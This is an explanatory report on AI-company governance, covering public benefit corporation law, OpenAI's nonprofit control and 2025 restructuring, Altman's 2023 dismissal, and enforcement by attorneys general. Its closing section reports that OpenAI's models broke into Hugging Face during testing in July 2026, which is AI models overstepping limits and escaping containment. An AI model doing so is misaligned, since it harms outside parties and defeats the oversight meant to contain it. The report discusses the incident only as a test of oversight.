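The $2 million threshold applies when a listed company is worth more than $100 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so plaintiffs need $2 million of stock rather than 2% of the company, which would be $35 billion. That is about one part in 875,000 of the company, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. OpenAI is not listed, so plaintiffs would need 2% of its stock, or about $17 billion at its June 2026 valuation of $840 billion. Few holders besides the Foundation and Microsoft have that much. A stock-market listing would reduce the threshold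 to $2 million.

The low threshold could let outsiders buy enough shares to sue. A charity worried about AI could gain standing by investing $2 million of its savings in Anthropic shares, which it could sell later. It would have to buy early, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision. An ordinary investor has little reason to sue. If a lawsuit forced a delay that cut the share price by 1%, a plaintiff with $2 million of stock would lose $20,000 and gain only the same extra safety as everyone else.

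Until 2020, the threshold applied only to derivative suits, as Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. It now covers every action to enforce the duty to balance, so a small stockholder cannot avoid it by suing in their own name.

### The first court ruling

Thirteen years passed before a Delaware court ruled on what a PBC's directors owe. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a student lender. In early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and risked breaching the terms of its own debt. Two lenders that already owned about 25% of the company offered $20 million in rescue financing, on terms that would eventually raise their stake to nearly 85%, according to Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026), an account by the law firm that represented one of them. A committee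 of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and then accepted the lenders' offer.

Other stockholders sued, relying on a rule from the 1986 case *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule does not bind the directors of a PBC in this way, because they cannot pursue the best price alone and also balance three sets of interests. Greco and Guarnera (2026) call this "landmark guidance" in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

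The judge then dismissed the claims under section 365. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent, and they challenged only its search for better offers, not how it had balanced the other interests. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, he also interpreted the phrase about "ordinary, sound judgment" as excluding corporate waste. In company law, waste is a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would agree to it, and courts very rarely find it.

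He left open whether judges should look more closely when a PBC sells control of itself and ask whether the directors' balance fell within a reasonable range. That could matter a great deal if someone tried to buy an AI developer, because a court could then examine the balance itself as well as how the directors reached it.

The plaintiffs in the MPower case wanted more money, and the balancing duty helped the directors defeat them. Nobody complained that the company had neglected its public benefit. A claim that a company had sacrificed safety for profit remains untested, but it would have little chance against an independent, informed board if waste is the only ground for faulting the board's decision. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. Such minutes can prove that directors discussed the public benefit, but they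 show very little about how much weight the directors gave it.

### What the form allows

The best argument for the public benefit corporation is that it lets directors openly give up profit. Some scholars doubt that this changes much, since ordinary boards can already justify most safety spending as good for the company in the long run. The form matters most when directors admit they are giving up stockholders' money to benefit others, or when they sell the company.

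The controlling stockholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, adopted a takeover defence to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the defence and held that directors must promote the company's value "for the benefit of its stockholders". If Craigslist had been a public benefit corporation with a suitable purpose, it could have made its culture part of its legal argument.

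The ruling on MPower extends this freedom to sales. Suppose one bidder offers $120 billion in cash for an AI company and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $100 billion in cash and would keep the team. The directors of an ordinary company would normally have to take the higher offer, but the directors of a PBC could take the lower one and give safety as their reason. A charter can go further than the statute, as OpenAI Group's does by excluding stockholders' interests from decisions on safety and security.

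The form may also help a company attract customers, staff and investors who share its purpose. In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) tested whether investors avoid PBCs, as standard financial theory suggests they would because the directors may give up profit. They matched records of every PBC registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024, including 5,588 corporations, with data on venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of ordinary companies.

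Part of that gap reflects which companies became PBCs and when. It shrinks to 2.9 percentage points when Chen and Mezzanotti leave out companies that converted after their founding and control for the year of incorporation. It hardly changes when they also control for industry and state. However, they had to use a language model to guess both from company names, and the model identified the industry correctly only 72% of the time.

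Companies that converted to PBCs provide better evidence that investors accept the form. Of those that raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment. Venture funds can often veto such a change, so most of these funds must at least have tolerated it.

Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the demand to investors with social aims. Funds that stated such aims were more likely to back PBCs, and investment in local PBCs fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering social goals. New PBC registrations fell from about 700 in 2020 to about 400 in 2023. The form therefore seems to help founders with a social purpose find investors who share it, rather than make any company easier to finance. An earlier study by Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, *The Future or Fancy*, suggested that PBC status may be only a secondary consideration for venture funds. Neither result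 shows whether PBCs treat the public better after they raise money.

### What the form leaves to stockholders

The duty to balance makes directors consider the public benefit, but it hardly ever dictates what they decide. Directors get the same legal protection whether they refuse an extra $1 billion for the sake of safety or take it. The duty therefore gives a board that wants to put safety first a good defence against its stockholders, but it does little to change how other boards act.

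Stockholders also choose the directors, unless the charter gives that power to someone else. If a PBC has one class of shares and no special protections, a fund that buys 51% of the shares can replace the directors at the next election. The new board can keep the PBC name and give profit far more weight, and a court will probably not object as long as the directors inform themselves and have no conflicts of interest. The board can also propose dropping PBC status, and the fund has enough votes to approve it. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust address this weakness by choosing most or all of the directors in place of ordinary investors.

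Delaware used to make it much harder for an ordinary company to become a PBC. The original 2013 law required the approval of 90% of the company's shares. Stockholders who objected also had appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it. The state lowered the required vote to two-thirds in 2015. In July 2020 it removed the special requirement, so a board's proposal and a majority of the outstanding voting shares are now enough. It also lowered the vote needed to stop being a PBC from two-thirds to a majority.

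The 2020 change makes founders more likely to try the form, because they need to persuade only a bare majority and know they can leave again, but the easy exit also makes the company's promise less valuable to anyone who relies on it. A charitable nonprofit without stock still cannot merge with a PBC, so an organisation like the OpenAI Foundation could not turn itself into one that way.

Any company can restore the higher exit vote in its charter. To find out how many do, Dammann collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock market by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. He compared 17 of them with 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

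| Protection | Listed PBCs that have it (of 19) |
| --- | --- |
| More than a majority vote needed to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Share classes with unequal votes | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| Certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental impact | 12 |
| At least one of the three | 16 |
| Charter terms that make it easier for stockholders to enforce the public benefit | 0 |

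Of the 15 companies that did not protect their PBC status with a higher voting threshold, 13 set one for changes to other parts of their charters, so they knew how to make a provision hard to change. Their charters also restricted stockholders' lawsuits about as much as ordinary companies' charters did.

Dammann is fairly hopeful because 16 of the 19 companies had some kind of protection. But five of those 16 had only the B Lab certificate, which describes a company's past conduct and does not bind it in future. Unequal voting protects the purpose only while the founders believe in it. That leaves four companies whose charters prevented a simple majority from ending their PBC status.

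Listed PBCs also resembled other companies in board make-up and in ratings for environmental and social performance. This is weak evidence that the form fails to change behaviour, because such ratings are crude and 19 companies are a small sample. Dammann thinks lawyers' inexperience explains some of the weak charters. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had handled only one PBC listing, and companies with more experienced lawyers tended to adopt stronger protections. He therefore advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the statute.

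### How xAI took and dropped the status

Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, for only about 13 months. It incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and amended its charter that April to become a benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment in general. In May 2024 it amended the charter again to end that status (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

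The purpose was so general that it didn't mention AI. But Nevada requires benefit corporations to publish a yearly report on their impact, as The Decoder noted when xAI's status became known. In this respect, xAI had a stricter duty than Delaware imposes on Anthropic or OpenAI, until it gave up its benefit corporation status.

xAI did not announce the change, and for more than a year hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed. When it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, it described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again as late as May 2025. That month Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Altman made the same mistake while defending OpenAI's plan to become a PBC. The form had become "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs", he wrote, and he gave Anthropic and xAI as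 his examples.

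## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI already had a stricter structure than a public benefit corporation when Altman made that comparison. It began as a charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit business. In theory, control by a charity is the firmest way to hold a company to a purpose.

### How a charity controls a company

A charity controls a company by holding the rights that owners would otherwise have, above all the right to choose the company's directors. The charity's own directors exercise these rights, while the company can trade, hire and borrow like any other. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, controls the corporation that makes the Firefox browser.

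OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015 set it up as a charity with no capital stock, so nobody could buy it. The certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, anything left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government. The directors owed their duty to the charitable purpose and could turn down a profitable plan without having to show that doing so was good for investors.

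The directors were under much looser control. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California, included bylaws that made the directors the charity's only members. They elected and removed one another, and they could vote to amend the certificate. OpenAI later changed its purpose from the 2015 version, which was to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. An attorney general could go to court if the directors betrayed the purpose, but nobody outside the board could vote them out, so directors who had lost interest in the mission could choose successors who felt the same.

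### The for-profit company of 2019

OpenAI's founders, who included Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want Google to build AGI first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company, and answered to stockholders. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) collected this and similar statements when OpenAI later tried to depart from that position.

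Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, which was far too little. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI also had to compete for researchers with companies that could pay them in shares.

In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary. It transferred some of its assets to the new company in return for a stake, at a price based on an independent valuation. A cap limited what investors could receive. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to OpenAI's Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might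 conflict with the mission. Altman later called this structure a "strange intermediate" between a nonprofit and an ordinary company.

### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that, as another safeguard, AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft had invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence did not cover AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI, the nonprofit could have kept it off the market, subsidised access to it or handed it to a government, and Microsoft would have had no contractual right to it.

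OpenAI's position was that the charity's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which left the board plenty of room for judgement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

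That test made the clause much weaker. Microsoft could lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they could claim. A system might do most human work and still fail the test if competition kept its price low.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032, even if OpenAI built AGI before then. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

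The current terms date from April 2026, when OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced that Microsoft's licence through 2032 was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and regardless of how far its technology advances. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The changes gave OpenAI commercial freedom, but the charity lost its contractual means of keeping AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. OpenAI gave up this safeguard, like the profit cap, when its leaders thought AGI was close.

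### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the charity's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board.

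They had the legal power to do this. Under the bylaws filed in 2017, which OpenAI may have amended by then, four of six members could remove a director by signing a document, without a meeting or notice. The four who remained could dismiss the chief executive with or without cause. They needed no investor's consent, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, but it gave no examples. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* later showed that Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" (Marketing AI Institute). Toner told an interviewer that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations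 from Altman, all four directors had stopped believing him (Fortune, 2024).

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she worked to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. The same day Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed it.

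Investors looked for legal ways to force the board to act, and competitors tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that other directors were more supportive, which Toner disputes. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back.

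The directors could lawfully have refused. The charity would still have controlled OpenAI's models, name and contracts. But if everyone who signed the letter had left, OpenAI would have had only 23 employees. The others would have been at Microsoft, which had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so they could have continued the work where the charity had no authority. Nobody knows how many would have gone. The signatories threatened to leave "imminently" if the directors stayed, but on Monday the board was still prepared to test whether they would.

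The new board's first members were D'Angelo, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, whom staff had suggested as a director in their letter (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023)). The board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

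OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. The committee that commissioned the report belonged to a board that owed its position to Altman's return. The findings may still be right, and some of them favour the old directors.

### Did the structure fail?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, has called the charity's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 give his view some support. The directors used their most important power, dismissing the chief executive, but reversed the decision within days, and most of them lost their seats. Later directors would know that they might lose theirs too if they tried the same thing.

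The directors also made the outcome more likely by having no successor who would defend the decision and by giving staff a vague explanation for removing a popular leader. Sutskever has since agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience (TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was rushed* (2025)). But if the directors had warned Microsoft or questioned Altman first, he would have had time to organise against them.

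Another reading is that the structure did what its designers intended. It gave final legal authority to people with no duty to investors, and no court forced them to reverse their decision. They gave way because staff and Microsoft could take most of the organisation's value elsewhere. The 2019 safeguards limited what investors could demand but did nothing to stop employees from leaving together for a partner that already had the technology.

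These explanations are partly compatible, and the last two fit the evidence better than the claim that formal control meant nothing. A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to hold out, but it would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power and could not have changed the licence that autumn. A charity that wants its control to survive such a conflict must address these dependencies in advance, for example by using several computing suppliers and limiting a partner's right to use the charity's technology after hiring its staff.

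The episode is weaker evidence about whether the charity could have stopped a dangerous product. WilmerHale found that the board had not dismissed the chief executive over concerns about safety or the pace of development. Staff who would resign over his dismissal might accept a three-month delay to one model, especially if the board could show them a failed test.

### The plan to end the charity's control

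A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares and carry out charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general had begun a review that October, after the first news of the plan.

Not For Private Gain, a letter published in April 2025, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's proposed restructuring. The signatories included legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. They argued that OpenAI's mission was to make AGI go well for humanity, whoever built it, and quoted Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If that is right, a new structure is not justified merely because it would help OpenAI build AGI sooner. The signatories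 also argued that no sum of money could advance the charity's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company. They added that, under Delaware law, a nonprofit has no power to take a step that clearly threatens its charitable purpose, even if directors without a personal stake approve it.

The letter also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power to hold the business to the mission, and that only stockholders could then sue, most of whom would want more profit.

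The price was also a problem. In February 2025 Musk and his partners offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, while press reports had put the stake that OpenAI planned to give the charity at about $30 billion. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a competitor's ploy. But a charity that sells control has to explain why it accepts less than someone else has offered, so the bid made the lower price harder to justify.

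On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers replied to a separate petition in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked California to act. The lawyers could now deny that OpenAI was planning any "conversion" of the charity, and they added that Musk's bid was irrelevant because control would not change hands. Keeping the charity in control thus answered the main objection and removed the need to put a price on control.

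The lawyers also defended the 2019 reorganisation, arguing that the charity had received fair value for its assets and that its stake in the business had always served charitable purposes. They said it was proper to pay employees with shares because OpenAI could not otherwise attract the people it needed.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object. The table is based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

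| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity's role in the business | Full management control | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can block decisions on safety and security |
| What those running the business must put first | The mission | Nothing; at best they balance the mission with other interests | The mission on safety and security; they balance on everything else |
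| Who would govern AGI | The charity | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the charity's powers over safety and directors |

### Class N shares

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through Class N common stock, which only it holds. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the company. It needs the same approval to issue more Class N shares, or most other shares that could vote in elections of directors, so new investors cannot dilute the Foundation's control.

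Other stockholders can also remove directors, but only with a two-thirds vote, and they may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal and every share had one vote, the owners of the other 74% would need about nine-tenths of their shares to support it. With the holdings of October 2025, they would need Microsoft's support, because employees and the remaining investors held only 47% between them. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Stockholders could use this right to punish a particular director, but it would be a poor way to take over the board.

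The Foundation has less direct power than the charity had in 2023, when the charity's board managed the business and could dismiss the chief executive. The PBC's board now makes such decisions. If the two boards disagreed about a chief executive, the Foundation would have to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them.

The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N shares. The shares are a strong barrier against investors and managers, but a much weaker one against the Foundation's own directors, who need only notify the attorneys general before agreeing to reduce the shares' rights.

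### Did the change serve the charity?

OpenAI's first argument for restructuring was that it needed to raise money. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Others had invested on condition that OpenAI change it. By October 2025, Altman put the company's financial obligations over the next few years at $1.4 trillion. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI could not pay for computing power and staff, companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

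This is a good argument for simpler shares but a weak one for ending the charity's control. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control, and investors stayed. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment around the time of the October announcement, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. Investors were evidently willing to invest in a company whose directors a charity appoints, although the charity's control was weaker than before.

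OpenAI also argues that the charity has gained. The Foundation's ordinary shares make it one of the richest charities in the world, and it can spend some of that wealth before AGI arrives. It keeps the right to choose the PBC's directors, and the PBC has the same mission as the Foundation. OpenAI says the new structure lets the mission and commercial success "advance together".

Not For Private Gain agrees that the outcome is much better than the original plan, but still considers it contrary to the charitable mission. The main loss is in the directors' duty. The restructuring kept more of OpenAI's commitment to safety than of its commitment to broad benefit, because the mission-only rule covers safety and security, while many decisions about sharing the benefits of AI fall outside it. Suppose OpenAI could offer its best model almost free in poor countries at a cost of $1 billion a year.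 Before 2025, the charity's directors would have had to judge this by the mission alone. The PBC's directors may count the cost against it, and the law would protect them if they refused.

Critics also doubt that the Foundation will use the powers it kept. When the restructuring closed, all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI wanted to avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who know the business well can supervise it better. But these shared directors are judging themselves when the Foundation's board considers whether the PBC's directors have neglected the mission. The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

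Most of the directors are independent in that they do not work for OpenAI. However, Obsolete reported that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its growth. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap between the boards was a smaller problem than it looked, because the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission and the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

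Control by the Foundation can also protect the company's leaders. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors became loyal mainly to the business, their power over the PBC's board would mostly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, while Musk's bid was open, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover.

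## Who can enforce the promises: attorneys general, courts and safety statutes

The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders who could sue its directors or vote them out. It exists to serve everyone on Earth, but almost none of those people can take it to court.

### Why outsiders can seldom sue a charity

American states rely mainly on the attorney general to enforce a charity's obligations. If every beneficiary could sue, anyone who disliked a grant or a product could take the charity to court, and it might spend much of its money on lawyers. In Delaware, where OpenAI set up its charity, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice took OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those formed elsewhere. A charity's directors can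 usually sue too, and California's attorney general can authorise a private person to bring a case.

This spares charities many lawsuits, but it makes the public depend on two officials with many other duties. One of them, Delaware's attorney general, is elected by a state of about a million people but represents the world's eight billion in this role. If an attorney general decides not to act, a court will not normally order them to.

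Attorneys general also answer to voters who want jobs. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI's nonprofit mentions the company's "thousands of jobs" in its preamble, and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. That condition benefits California but does not advance the mission. An official who has won such a promise might hesitate to press the company hard enough to make it want to leave. California still sued OpenAI a year later, so the fear of losing a large employer did not prevent enforcement altogether.

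### Musk v. Altman

A donor can sometimes sue where the general public cannot, because a gift made for a specific purpose may create a charitable trust. Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, relied on this argument. He claimed that OpenAI took the money on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for the public, and that Altman and OpenAI broke that trust when they built a business for investors.

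A federal jury in California rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the sum at stake at $150 billion.

A donor in Musk's position can lose without any court deciding whether the charity kept to its purpose. He has to prove that his gifts carried binding conditions and sue in time. Musk sued in 2024 over changes that began in 2019, and OpenAI argued that he had waited too long. The case concerned one donor's claims, and the attorneys general were not parties to it, so the verdict does not stop them from suing or settle whether the 2025 restructuring served the mission.

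A private lawsuit can help enforcers even when the plaintiff loses. The trial brought out facts that OpenAI had not published, because directors testified under oath about how the nonprofit supervises the business and the parties had to hand over internal documents. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the year after the restructuring, draws on these documents to describe a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI signed it about two months after its agreement with California, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI came to more than $2 billion. Such a contract can still be fair if directors without a stake approved it, but an attorney general would want to check. Ten state attorneys general have since asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's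 dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

The restructuring agreements are two documents, one for each state, with largely the same terms. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in them.

The most important promises concern OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It had to remain a committee of the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI promised to give it a contractual right to approve the business's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safety measures, including a halt to a release. Its chair cannot be a director of the public benefit corporation that runs the business, but can attend all of the corporation's board meetings and receives any safety information that board receives.

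A committee of part-time directors also needs staff. The PBC must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the employees, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. On paper, this is a strong right. If the committee wanted 20 engineers to examine how the company tests its models, the Foundation's board could require the PBC to provide them, as long as the board acted reasonably.

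Other conditions are meant to separate the two boards and inform outsiders. Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's board decides who qualifies. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year.

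The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's mission, a change of control, a reduction in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan. He cannot veto the plan, however, and would have to persuade a judge to stop it, possibly within three weeks. The Foundation must also give advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, but with no minimum period.

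The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes over the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fines, so if OpenAI published a report late, a judge could order it to comply, but the company would face no automatic penalty. Ending the memorandum requires the consent of both OpenAI and the attorney general. This binds OpenAI's managers well, but a future attorney general who cared less about AI safety could agree to release the company from every condition.

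### The first year's record

Most public assessments of OpenAI's compliance come from advocacy groups. Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, and *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Readers can check many of the groups' facts against court transcripts and OpenAI's announcements, but the grades are more a matter of opinion. When Not For Private Gain marks a condition "presumed compliant", the label often means only that outsiders have no evidence either way.

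| Condition | Public record |
| --- | --- |
| The committee can halt or delay releases | Its chair testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The Foundation gets the staff and resources it needs | No known staff for overseeing the business |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Met in September 2026 |
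| Most PBC directors are independent | Altman is the only executive on the board, but most directors have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| The PBC publishes a report every year | None by early September 2026, and no sign of one since |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general regularly | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the meetings |
| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event has required notice |
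| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | No public confirmation |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | New protections for minors, but Florida's attorney general has sued over harms to users |

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, who told the jury in Musk's case that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that the company had not resisted. On other occasions the committee held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. So management does sometimes wait for the committee, but Kolter's account leaves out how long the delays lasted and what they cost the company. A three-month delay before a rival's launch would test the committee's independence much more than a three-day delay, which a company would have little reason to resist.

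Not For Private Gain found no one whose job is to help the committee oversee the business. The Foundation had announced staff for its grants and general operations, but by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't do, but his description leaves out the supervision that the attorneys general had made a condition of the restructuring.

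The committee can presumably ask the PBC's employees for help, but those employees' careers depend on the managers whose decisions they would be checking. The Foundation's board has the final say over what resources it needs, so if the committee lacks its own staff, the board has either not asked for them or not insisted. Nearly all of the board's members are also directors of the PBC, which would have to pay for the staff.

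Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on that board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" and says it may have been a public relations move after a summer of bad news. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI could have met the condition with someone far less worried about AI than Christiano. In July, it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a financial company that is an OpenAI customer, to both boards.

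The Foundation's board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. If dismissing a PBC director takes a simple majority, Kolter and Christiano, the two independent members, would need four more votes, all from people who serve alongside that director. They can still ask awkward questions and have the answers recorded in the minutes, which would help an attorney general later.

The missing annual report may not be a failure, but if it is, it is the easiest one to prove, because anyone can see whether a report exists. A year had passed by October 28, 2026, but the memorandum gives no date for the report, so OpenAI might argue that the first one need only cover the first year and can appear some time after it ends. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee intervened, what staff it has, and whether its rights would survive a stock-market listing.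 The memorandum requires only that the report "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", so a brochure about scientific discoveries and free ChatGPT accounts might satisfy it.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

The committee's best-known power, stopping a release, did not help when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the harm happened during tests, before anyone proposed releasing the newest of these models. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked in advance how the company contained and monitored such tests. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee asked, or whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs.

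Kolter receives the safety information that goes to the PBC's board, but the memorandum does not require managers to report incidents to either board. If engineers notice a problem and decide that it is minor, the committee may never hear about it. OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack with its own models, so its managers could not have reported the connection before then. The contract between the Foundation and the PBC is not public and may contain a stricter reporting duty.

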